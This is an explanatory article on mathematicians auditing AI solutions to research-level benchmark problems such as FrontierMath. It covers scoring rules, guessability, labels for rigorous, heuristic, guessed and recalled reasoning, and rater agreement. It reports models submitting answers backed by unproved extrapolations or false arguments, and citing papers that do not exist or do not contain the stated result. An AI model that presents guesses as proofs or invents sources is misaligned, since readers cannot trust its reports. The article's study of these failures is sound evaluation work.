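# Mathematicians' audits of AI reasoning on research-level problems with checkable answers

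## What does a checked final answer show, and what does it leave out?

Since late 2024, researchers have tested AI language models on mathematics that can occupy a specialist for hours or days, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Two of the best known are FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test in which mathematics is the largest subject. Both consist of answer-checked problems, in which the model gives a short final answer, usually a number or a symbolic expression, and a program compares it with a stored reference answer. How the model reached its answer does not affect the mark.

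Mathematicians care about how an answer was reached, since a result without a proof is only a conjecture. Between 2024 and 2026, some of them audited AI answers that had received full marks. They read the solutions and judged whether the model had proved its answer, relied on an unproved pattern, guessed, or taken the result from known work.

### Why benchmark makers mark answers

The main reason is the labour of checking full solutions. A test of ten models on 300 problems produces 3,000 solutions, and each needs a reader who knows the field. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, describes the checking of ordinary written proofs as "extremely labor intensive". Its alternative is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but writing a proof in Lean also takes labour. When an OpenAI model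 settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's standard library did not yet contain.

Comparing two integers takes almost no effort, and no two markers will disagree about the result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a sister project of open problems accepts only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read an AI-generated proof each time. *First Proof* (2026), a paper that sets AI systems research questions calling for proofs, notes that short answers also suit reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky shortcut is rewarded as much as a proof.

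A correct final answer can come from a false argument, as a small case shows. Suppose every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at one point inside the circle. With one, two, three and four points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A solver who assumes the doubling continues will answer 16 for five points, which is correct, and 32 for six, where the true number is 31. On the five-point question, this solver gets the same full marks as one who proved the correct formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 + n(n−1)/2 + 1. Checking the final answer therefore exposes an unproved assumption only if the assumption is false and makes the answer wrong.

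### How FrontierMath poses and marks its problems

Epoch AI released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 with original, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The core set had 300 problems in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly hard undergraduate or olympiad work, Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 has exploratory problems like those a doctoral student meets early on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses the phrase "research-level" only for Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that followed in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of these. According to henry, each contributor spent several weeks on research in their own area, then condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

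Almost all of FrontierMath's problems are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents the original version, in which ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 were public. Scores were based on the remaining 290 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 from Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the current version, describes the procedure. The model receives the problem and the type of object the answer should be. It can think at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds a call, with the usual libraries for algebra, number theory and graphs. It then submits a small Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often an integer or an expression in the algebra package SymPy. The function may also do some computing, for at most 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero.

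That scoring rule doesn't penalize guessing. The model also has a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and once it reaches 660,000 it has to submit an answer in its next message, even if it hasn't finished. Epoch AI asks the model in the prompt to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't count toward the score.

When wrong guesses carry no penalty, the problems themselves have to be hard to guess. According to a summary on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the paper that introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 required that a solver who has not done most of the mathematical work should have less than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the problems were meant to be "guessproof", with large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers. In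 an early wording, one of the public problems had the answer 281718171540, a twelve-digit number that a solver would be very unlikely to guess.

The rule works well against blind guessing but much less well against a solver who computes the first few cases by machine, fits a formula to them and evaluates it at the required value, because an unproved formula can produce a twelve-digit number as easily as a theorem can. How well a problem resists this depends on its author, and authors seem to have taken the rule with varying seriousness. In a reply to the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". This contributor had treated guess-resistance as a critical constraint, but cited another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, as saying that he had not fully absorbed it.

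On Tier 4, models have received full marks for solutions with unjustified assumptions. When the tier was released, henry writes, AI models had solved only three of its problems across all their attempts, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not adequately justified. The same habit may also lead models to a wrong answer. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, the author of a problem that was still unsolved suspects that models fail it because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt that proof in his own research, where he learned that the truth was subtler.

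Sometimes the reference answer or the grading program is wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a defect in its grading program for one Tier 4 problem and gave credit to five model versions that had answered correctly. It also found that the wording of the public problem with the twelve-digit answer did not match what its author had intended, and that several models had correctly solved the problem as printed.

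The essay itself raises a different doubt, about the kind of problem that the format attracts. Its author, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), had helped to select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones, because the idea was often obvious to anyone with practice and the difficulty lay in calculating correctly. The author argues that this would explain why OpenAI's model o3-mini (high) could reach 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own test and yet, as far as the author knew, could not solve a single recent IMO problem, where the task is to write a proof. The author's own trials were mostly on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian high school competition, where the AI models of the day solved roughly 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the hardest, which are worth six points. Elliot Glazer,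 Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had also expected a model with a good FrontierMath score to win an IMO gold medal easily. He replied that OpenAI had given the model drastically more reasoning time than ordinary users get, which weakens the comparison. One person's trials in a chat window in March 2025 are weak evidence, and the model is long out of date. They do suggest that, at the time, even the people who knew the benchmark best could not infer a model's ability to write proofs from its answer score.

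OpenAI's access to FrontierMath also makes it harder to tell whether its models worked out an answer or had seen it before. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version, with solutions to 237, and to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the rest. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it did not, the reverse of what memorised solutions would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55% respectively. These results are hard to reconcile with substantial memorisation, although with so few problems they cannot rule out an occasional remembered answer.

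### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 public questions from more than a hundred subjects. About a thousand of them (41%) are in mathematics. Of all the questions, 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer. The model being tested writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. A second AI model, o3-mini, compares that final answer with the reference answer, allowing equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Contributors supplied a worked solution for every question, but the judge's task is to compare answers.

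A blind guess among five options succeeds one time in five, so the multiple-choice part cannot come close to FrontierMath's 1% limit. The developers report that models scored higher on those questions than on the exact-answer ones.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The dates matter because an audit of a model from early 2025 concerns a system that failed most of FrontierMath, while an audit from late 2026 concerns one that gets nearly all of Tier 4 right. The table draws on the sources above and on two more: Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on runs with large computing budgets, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model.

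| Date | Model | Problems | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | leading models at launch | original set | under 2% | henry |
| early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Tiers 1–3 | 11% | Epoch AI's run, in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* |
| July 2025 | best model at launch of Tier 4 | Tier 4 | about 5% | henry |
| autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 31% | Epoch AI |
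| spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6% | OpenAI |

These figures come from tests run in different ways, so they are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini (high) is nearly three times Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's test, says OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and limits) or more computing time, or the gap may come from the choice of problems, since OpenAI used 180 and Epoch AI 290. Epoch AI also raised its own token budget tenfold in November 2025. The 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (15 of 48 problems) comes from a test that staff ran by hand on the ChatGPT website after the automated set-up kept timing out.

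Repeating a run also changes the result. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems through the website and six through the automated set-up, and the two runs together solved eight different problems.

The largest break came in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all the problems. Scores from before and after are not directly comparable, because later models faced a different set with different reference answers. The repairs may explain some of the rise from 38% to the summer's scores. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, so one problem is worth 2.4 percentage points in a score on the private set. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its best result at any effort setting, and 40 correct answers out of 41 would give that score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 87.8% in OpenAI's table and 90.2% in henry's article, a difference of one problem.

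In the same article, henry reports that Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that for every problem, some model has submitted the correct answer at least once. This does not require one model to solve them all in a single run.

### Four records of a solution

To examine the reasoning behind a correct answer, an auditor needs something to read. A developer or tester might provide any of four different things.

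The raw trace is the full text a model generates while it works on a problem, before it writes its reply. It includes false starts, small cases, and any point where the model assumes a pattern holds and moves on. It can be extremely long.

Summarized reasoning is a shortened or rewritten version of the raw trace, which a developer shows in its place. OpenAI, for instance, published its results on gaps between prime numbers with the proofs and an "abridged chain of thought". An abridgement can be accurate and still omit a line an auditor needs, such as a statement that a step is only a guess.

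The write-up is the explanation that the model gives the user along with its answer, and it is distinct from both of these. On FrontierMath, it is the text that the prompt requests before submission. The model writes it after it already has an answer, so a neat derivation in the write-up may have played no part in finding that answer. In principle, a model could also work carefully and then produce a sketchy write-up. An auditor who has only the write-up can judge whether its argument is valid, but that doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

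The tool log records the code that the model ran and the searches it made. Epoch AI lets models look up mathematical papers in some of its runs, and the log may show that the decisive step came from one of those papers. FrontierMath's Python tool keeps nothing in memory between calls, so each call in the log is a complete program that a mathematician can rerun to see which cases the model computed before it settled on a formula.

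## How does a reader tell a rigorous solution from a heuristic, guessed or recalled one?

Much of a solution to a research-level problem is routine and quick for a specialist to check. The reader's first task is to find the decisive step, the claim that reduces the rest of the problem to calculation. In the circle problem, this step is the rule for the number of regions, and putting n = 5 into that rule is arithmetic.

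The reader then asks what supports the step: a proof, a published theorem that actually contains the claim, checked cases, or nothing. Next, the reader asks whether the model worked the step out during the solution or took it from known work, either from memory or through a search.

Four labels cover the possible findings. A solution is rigorous if the model has proved every step the answer needs or correctly cited a result that supplies it. It is heuristic if the answer rests on at least one plausible but unproved step, such as a pattern extended from small cases. It is guessed if the model gave the answer without an argument or computation that supports it over other possible answers. It is recalled if the model took the answer or its decisive step from known work and did not derive it.

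The labels "rigorous", "heuristic" and "guessed" rate the argument, while "recalled" describes where it came from, so one solution may need two labels. A solution whose decisive step is a recalled theorem is still rigorous if the model cites the theorem correctly and checks its conditions, just as mathematicians constantly use theorems they have never proved themselves.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They want evaluators to judge a model's written reasoning for validity and, separately, for faithfulness, which is usually taken to mean that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. They also divide what an auditor would call recall into memorization and comprehension. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of a text seen before, and it tends to fail once the wording changes much. Comprehension is a learned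 association that survives paraphrase but involves no step-by-step search. This suggests testing a model by changing the numbers in the problem. A memorized answer should then fail, whereas a theorem the model knows how to apply should carry over.

### Signs and hard cases

A rigorous solution states the decisive claim in full generality and gives an argument that covers every case. If the problem asks for a maximum, the solution needs an example that attains it and a proof that nothing exceeds it, but models often supply only the example.

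Solutions that rely on computer calculations are harder to classify. A program that runs through a finite list of cases can complete a proof, provided the model has shown that the list is exhaustive. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he had written. In the only correct attempt, the model submitted a program that it could not run at the required size during the session, and called the result "our best guess". The solution is rigorous if the program's counting rules all follow from proved facts, and heuristic if any of them is a conjecture. The model's doubts don't help the reader decide which it is, because the model expressed doubt in all eleven attempts.

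The usual sign of a heuristic solution is a table of small cases followed immediately by a general formula. In the tool log, this appears as a loop over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no later argument for arbitrary n. Other signs are theorems applied without checking their conditions and approximations with no bound on the error. It is harder to judge whether a gap is too large, because every published proof omits steps, and a specialist may fill in a line that another mathematician would regard as unproved.

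Guesses are easiest to see when a problem asks for all solutions of an equation. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI solutions to olympiad problems, gives the example of finding every function f on the real numbers with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries simple forms, notices that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as the answer. The answer is correct, but the model has shown only that these functions are solutions, not that there are no others. If it had also tried several other families of functions and found that they failed, it would have had some evidence for its answer over the alternatives, and "heuristic" would be a fairer label than "guess".

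Some correct answers come with a plainly false argument, and the four labels fit these badly. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, includes a good example from the 2024 IMO. A snail must cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from the first row to the last. Hidden monsters occupy 2022 cells, one in each row except the first and last, with at most one in any column. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers what it has seen. The question is how many attempts it needs to be certain of crossing, and the answer is 3.

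Deep Think answered 3 in four of ten trials. Each time it sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then argued that a third attempt must succeed, without giving the path. This plan fails when the monsters are in diagonally adjacent cells. Without that false step, nothing supports 3 over 2022, the model's answer in another four trials, so "guessed" is closer than "heuristic". But the problem was public before the model's knowledge cut-off, so the model may have remembered the 3. An auditor in such a case would do best to record that the argument is invalid and leave the origin of the answer open.

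Readers can often tell that a formula may have been recalled because it appears without a derivation, with a theorem's name or a citation attached, or because the tool log contains a search that returned it. Confirming this is harder, since the reader has to open the cited paper. Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician who tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research for Epoch AI, found that in six of them it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. He concluded that every reference would need checking by hand.

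A reader also can't rule out recall just because no source is known. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature. An AI model then found it in slides he had written and forgotten. If the model had used the formula without naming the slides, he might well have concluded that the model had derived it.

### A worked example: the stack-sorting map

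One of FrontierMath's public problems is a small example of all this. According to Epoch AI, Deep Think was among the first models to solve an early, misworded version of it. The problem is more straightforward than the benchmark aims for. To solve it, a model has to recognise that the function is the stack-sorting map and that the question is about descents.

A permutation is an ordering of the numbers 1 to n, and a descent is a place where an entry is larger than the one right after it. The permutation 2413 has one descent, from 4 to 1. To apply the stack-sorting map s, write the permutation as LnR, where n is the largest entry, L is everything before it and R is everything after it. Then

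s(LnR) = s(L)s(R)n,

and s leaves an empty list empty. In other words, the largest entry moves to the end, and the same rule applies to each of the two remaining pieces, with that piece's own largest entry in the role of n.

For n = 3, the permutation 231 has L = 2 and R = 1, so s(231) = 213, which has one descent. The other five permutations all become 123, which has none, so the mean number of descents after applying s is 1/6.

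For n = 4 there are 24 permutations, six for each position of the 4.

| Position of 4 | Result of applying s | Total descents over six permutations |
|---|---|---|
| first | s of the other three entries, then 4 | 1 |
| second | the entry before 4, the other two in increasing order, then 4 | 4 |
| third | the two entries before 4 in increasing order, the entry after it, then 4 | 4 |
| last | s of the other three entries, then 4 | 1 |

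When 4 is first or last, the other three entries follow the same pattern as for n = 3. When 4 is second, there is a descent if the entry before it is 2 or 3, which happens in four of the six permutations. When 4 is third, there is a descent if the entry after it is 1 or 2, which also happens in four of six. The total is 10, so the mean is 10/24.

Defant (2020), in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*, proved an exact formula for this mean. For permutations of n numbers it is

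(n + 1)(3 − S) − 1, where S = 1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(n+1)!

For n = 3, S is 65/24, and the formula gives 4 × 7/24 − 1 = 1/6. For n = 4, S is 163/60, and the formula gives 5 × 17/60 − 1 = 5/12, or 10/24. Both values match the hand count. Defant states the theorem for permutations of n − 1 numbers and counts descents plus one. A solver who overlooks that shift will cite a correct theorem but get the wrong value, 1 instead of 1/6 for n = 3.

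As n grows, S approaches e, and the mean divided by n approaches 3 − e, or 0.281718171540… These twelve decimals match the digits of the answer to an early wording of one public problem, so this is evidently the same problem.

A rigorous solution has to establish the formula for every n. Defant does so with free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters. Using his own indexing, he divides the mean for each n by n, takes the results as the coefficients of a power series, and shows that the series equals (1 + 2z − e^z)/(1 − z). Dividing by 1 − z replaces each coefficient with the sum of the coefficients up to and including it, so the coefficient of zⁿ is 3 minus the sum of 1/j! for j from 0 to n, as the theorem states.

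A reader should be wary of a much shorter derivation. Defant remarks that it is unclear how standard methods could prove even that the mean divided by n has a limit. The method used above for n = 4 extends to larger n, but it requires knowing how often a descent appears where s(L) meets s(R). One can find that count for four numbers by listing the possibilities, but finding it for general n is the decisive step. A solution that takes the general count from a table of values is heuristic, however careful the rest may be.

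A fully heuristic solution needs no theory. A short program gives means of 0, 0, 1/6, 10/24 and 83/120 for n from 1 to 5. Adding 1 to each and dividing by n + 1 gives 1/2, 1/3, 7/24, 17/60 and 203/720. These numbers fall by 1/6, 1/24, 1/120 and 1/720, which are 1/3!, 1/4!, 1/5! and 1/6!. Anyone who spots the factorials can write down the whole formula and compute as many decimals as the question demands. The formula is true, but nothing in the solution distinguishes it from the doubling rule for the circle, which also fits five cases but is false. Epoch AI found that when Deep Think tried to derive the formula from scratch, it succeeded only by extrapolating from small values of n.

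A model might guess that the limit is 3 − e because e often turns up in questions about random permutations. The guess would be right, but the same reasoning supports e − 2 or 1/e equally well. If the write-up contains only the number, a reader can't tell whether the model guessed it or remembered it.

Deep Think's other route was to recall the correct formula, which it attributed to a 2000 paper by Bousquet-Mélou that does not contain it. When asked about this, it named the right paper but the wrong journal, garbled the formula through a formatting error, and supplied two links that did not work. The first version is recalled but not rigorous as written, because its decisive step rests on a source that doesn't support it. With the second, a reader can look up the formula in the right paper and fix the other errors. It seems reasonable to call the corrected solution both recalled and rigorous,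 since the wrong journal name is a clerical error and the theorem does appear in the paper the model now cites.

### The rubrics that auditors have used

Actual audits have used several other schemes, and most of them address only one of the two questions.

The least structured evidence is a free comment from the problem's author, which Epoch AI has requested when a model solves a problem that no other model has solved. Jonathan Novak, whose Tier 4 problem Deep Think solved, replied that it was one of a large class of limits in random matrix theory that yield to essentially the same argument, and that the model took the approach he had in mind. His comment tells a reader a good deal about the method and its familiarity, but not whether the model proved each step. On a test problem by another mathematician, Dan Romik, Epoch AI reports that the model recognised the relevant known techniques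 and applied them heuristically, which addresses both familiarity and rigour. Free comments can capture details that a fixed form would leave out, but they are hard to count because each author chooses what to discuss.

Survey ratings have the opposite weakness, because they are easy to compare but describe the problems rather than the solutions. For Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI asked problem authors to rate from 1 to 5 how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity their problems demanded. Deep Think did somewhat worse on problems with high ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), and creativity ratings made little difference (−0.09). A model may still solve a problem rated 5 for creativity by recalling a formula.

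Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators, who were former olympiad medallists or had doctoral-level training, mark each solution as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For solutions that were not correct, the evaluators recorded which of six fallacies they contained. Two of these correspond closely to "heuristic": Proof by Example, which draws a general conclusion from a few instances, and Proposal Without Verification, which gives a method with no justification. Solution by Trial-and-Error is mostly guessing. Invented facts, circular reasoning and serious calculation mistakes cover false arguments that don't fit well under "rigorous", "heuristic", "guessed" or "recalled". The scheme doesn't record whether a proof was recalled, so a correct proof copied from memory gets the same mark as an original one.

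Points for partial progress give a finer scale. Naskręcki divided the official solution to his problem into seven steps and awarded one point for each step the model fully discovered and half a point for each it partly discovered. He also sorted the submissions by type: six programs, three numerical guesses interpolated from small cases, and two answers of zero. He produced the analysis with the AI tool Claude Code. One attempt earned 4.5 of 7 points with a wrong answer. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that when proofs are graded against a reference solution, a correct proof by another route may not match it, so such a proof could score badly on Naskręcki's scale.

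In the largest of these efforts, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges used the simplest scale, marking more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect, with a written reason. The guidelines addressed the problem of gap size by specifying how much a proof could omit and still pass. Judges could also abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs.

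When a proof is written in formal notation, a program can judge it instead of a person. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) have models write proofs in a small logical language, and a program finds the first substantive error. The program gives the same verdict each time it checks a proof. However, the problems are exercises in abstract logic, very different from the mathematics in FrontierMath, and a model may still have recalled a formally valid proof.

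### Do two readers give the same label?

If one mathematician calls a solution rigorous and another calls it heuristic, a count of rigorous solutions depends on who did the reading. The simplest check is to have two people label the same solutions and report how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck, though, and the usual correction for it is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

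kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two mathematicians sort 40 solutions into rigorous and heuristic. Both call 22 of them rigorous and both call 10 heuristic, so they agree on 32, or 80%. Of the other eight, only the first mathematician calls six rigorous, and only the second calls two rigorous. The first therefore labels 70% of the solutions rigorous, and the second 60%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on average on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, or 54%, of the solutions. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

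The highest possible value is 1, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies a widely used scale by Landis and Koch to human and AI annotators. On that scale, by convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

Raw agreement misleads most when nearly every solution gets the same label. Suppose each mathematician calls 38 of the 40 solutions heuristic and two rigorous, but they have no rigorous solution in common. They agree on 36 of 40, or 90%, yet chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real case in which three AI models agreed on most items in one category because they had marked nearly all of them "False", but their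 kappa values were low.

Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs, and the verdicts matched on 90.4% of those. The authors infer that a single judge errs about 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently. About 43% of the whole corpus was correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80, which is good. The independence assumption is weaker, because for most of the project judges could see an AI-generated summary of possible problems in the proof, and two judges with the same summary might overlook the same error. The authors found no sign that the summaries biased the verdicts. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

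Readers may agree less about where a proof's ideas came from than about whether the proof is correct. In *PriorProof* (2026), a paper on measuring the novelty of proof techniques, three raters compared 76 pairs of proofs. Kappa for each pair of raters was between 0.46 and 0.55, and all three agreed on 49 of the 76. Novelty is not quite the same as recall, since a model can rediscover a well-known technique for itself. The material also differs too much from the competition proofs for a direct comparison.

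The other schemes provide less evidence of how well evaluators agree. Naskręcki's scores and the problem authors' comments each give one mathematician's view of his own problem. In Mahdavi and colleagues' study, a team lead reviewed the evaluators' labels and discussed borderline cases separately. That makes the labels more consistent but doesn't measure how often two evaluators would have agreed on their own.

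An audit with several judges also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared such rules for panels of AI judges and found that requiring a unanimous pass let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote, but also accepted fewer good ones. The same trade-off would apply to a panel of mathematicians, so auditors who want to avoid overstating the number of rigorous solutions have reason to prefer unanimity.

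Kappa also has to suit the scale. When solutions are scored out of seven, a disagreement between 4 and 5 matters less than one between 0 and 7. *RefGrader* (2025), a paper on automated proof grading, cites Cohen's weighted kappa of 1968, which accounts for this. The four labels raise a different problem because they overlap. One reader could label Deep Think's corrected solution to the stack-sorting problem "rigorous" and another could label it "recalled", and kappa would count this as a disagreement although both are right. An audit can avoid this by having each reader record validity and origin separately, with a kappa for each.

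## What did mathematicians find in o3-mini's raw reasoning on FrontierMath?

FrontierMath's makers warned from the start that a correct answer might rest on poor reasoning. Their November 2024 paper, quoted in Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, reports that on one problem a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer accurately, without any deeper understanding of the mathematics.

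The FrontierMath paper added that guessing must fail on the overwhelming majority of the problems, since the models scored so low. That is a fair inference about the problems, but it is weak evidence about how the models got their few correct answers. The best two of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 2%. If a model could guess 1% of the answers, the limit that the problem writers were supposed to respect, guesses could make up half of a 2% score, but only about a thirtieth of the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini (high) a few months later. Blind guessing therefore cannot explain much of o3-mini's result. Extrapolating a formula from computed cases might explain more of it, but someone has to read the solutions to find out.

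Few mathematicians expected scores of that size so soon. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) quotes two Fields medallists who had reviewed some of the problems. Terence Tao thought that without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term was to use a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps helped by AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at, which were outside his area. According to AI World, Tao predicted that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years", while Igor Pak of UCLA expected some to fall within five or ten years and thought others might last fifty. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a participant's recollections of Epoch AI's problem-writing meeting in May 2025, describes a feeling at the launch that machines would not pass 5%, but within months they were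 scoring 10 to 25%. These forecasts were about difficulty and did not address whether a model that succeeded would have proved its answers.

### Glazer's first look at the traces

Mathematicians eventually read the reasoning of o3-mini (high), a smaller version of OpenAI's o3 run at high reasoning effort. OpenAI shared the raw traces, which developers rarely do. By March 2025, Elliot Glazer had the traces from the high-scoring run and was asking the problems' authors what they thought of them.

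In a comment posted that month, Glazer described the traces as extremely long. He said the model used its extra resources partly for an internal dialogue, where it did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and hallucinations (invented facts or results), then backtracked and kept going until it had a solution it was confident in. The remark is informal and gives no counts, but Glazer had seen the traces, and a polished write-up would probably not show this behaviour.

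Glazer was replying to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose author found this surprising. In the author's experience, the models seemed unable to tell plausible fake reasoning from a good proof. The author guessed that they must have a slight ability to do so, which long reasoning could amplify, perhaps through something like a majority vote inside the trace.

Suppose a model that rereads its own argument judges it correctly 60% of the time. The majority verdict of five rereadings is then right about 68% of the time, and that of 25 is right about 85% of the time. These figures assume that the rereadings are independent. A model that accepts the doubling rule for regions of a circle will probably accept it each time it rereads the argument, and repetition will not help.

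Self-correction can also raise the score without producing proofs. A model may conjecture a formula from four cases, compute a fifth, find a mismatch and try another formula. A formula that fits all five cases is more likely to be true, but the solution is still heuristic. Glazer's remark therefore helps to explain how o3-mini reached more correct answers, but it doesn't show how many of them the model proved.

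It is also unclear how closely these traces resemble what ordinary users of the model would have seen, since Glazer did not know how OpenAI had obtained its higher scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini (high) solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, not far below its 32% overall. But Epoch AI, testing the same model at medium effort, found a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. The traces may therefore show the model's best performance on hard problems.

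### The June 2025 review

Epoch AI published the mathematicians' analysis in June 2025. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #120*, summarises the findings as extreme erudition combined with a lack of precision, creativity and depth of understanding. Epoch AI singled out one mathematician's comment as summing up the findings. The mathematician compared the model to "a keen graduate student who has read extensively" and can name many results and authors. Experts soon notice that such a student is mostly repeating the material without having absorbed it. The mathematician wrote that the model was similarly good at recognising what was relevant, but could not extend it or apply it in a new way.

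This summary does not give the number of traces, the share that ended in a correct answer, or how often each weakness appeared, so it can't support a statement such as "o3-mini proved half of its correct answers". It also doesn't separate the traces that reached correct answers from those that didn't. That matters because the model failed on about two thirds of the problems even in OpenAI's own test. Unless the reviewers read a selection weighted towards successes, the summary mostly describes failed attempts.

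Some of these weaknesses would be more common than others in solutions with correct answers. Imprecision can mean a slip in a calculation or a vague step in an argument. A slip usually makes a twelve-digit answer wrong, so most solutions containing one are marked incorrect. A vague step doesn't affect the answer if the claim behind it is true. One would therefore expect solutions with correct answers to contain fewer miscalculations than the traces as a whole, but not necessarily fewer unproved claims.

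Lack of creativity is harder to classify. An uncreative solver will normally fail on a problem that needs a new idea. If it succeeds, the problem may have had an easier route than its author intended. Mathematicians saw this happen with the models they tried at the May 2025 meeting. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) reports that traces sometimes showed that a model had reached the right answer by solving a much simpler related problem.

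The comparison with a well-read student suggests that o3-mini recalled many of its decisive steps. A solution with recalled steps can still be rigorous, but the student in the comparison lacks the understanding to use remembered theorems reliably. An auditor would therefore want to know how often o3-mini applied a real theorem outside its conditions or relied on one that did not exist. Glazer reports that the model hallucinated but caught many of its hallucinations. A hallucination that the model corrected does no harm to the final argument, but the argument may depend on one that it missed, and a count of traces containing hallucinations would not separate these cases.

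### Was it only erudition?

If wide reading accounted for most of the models' success, they should do badly against people on problems that require little background. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition the organisation ran at MIT that bears on this, although it used a different OpenAI model, o4-mini at medium effort. Eight teams of four or five people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. The organisers wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, so they chose questions that needed less background or suited the participants' own fields.

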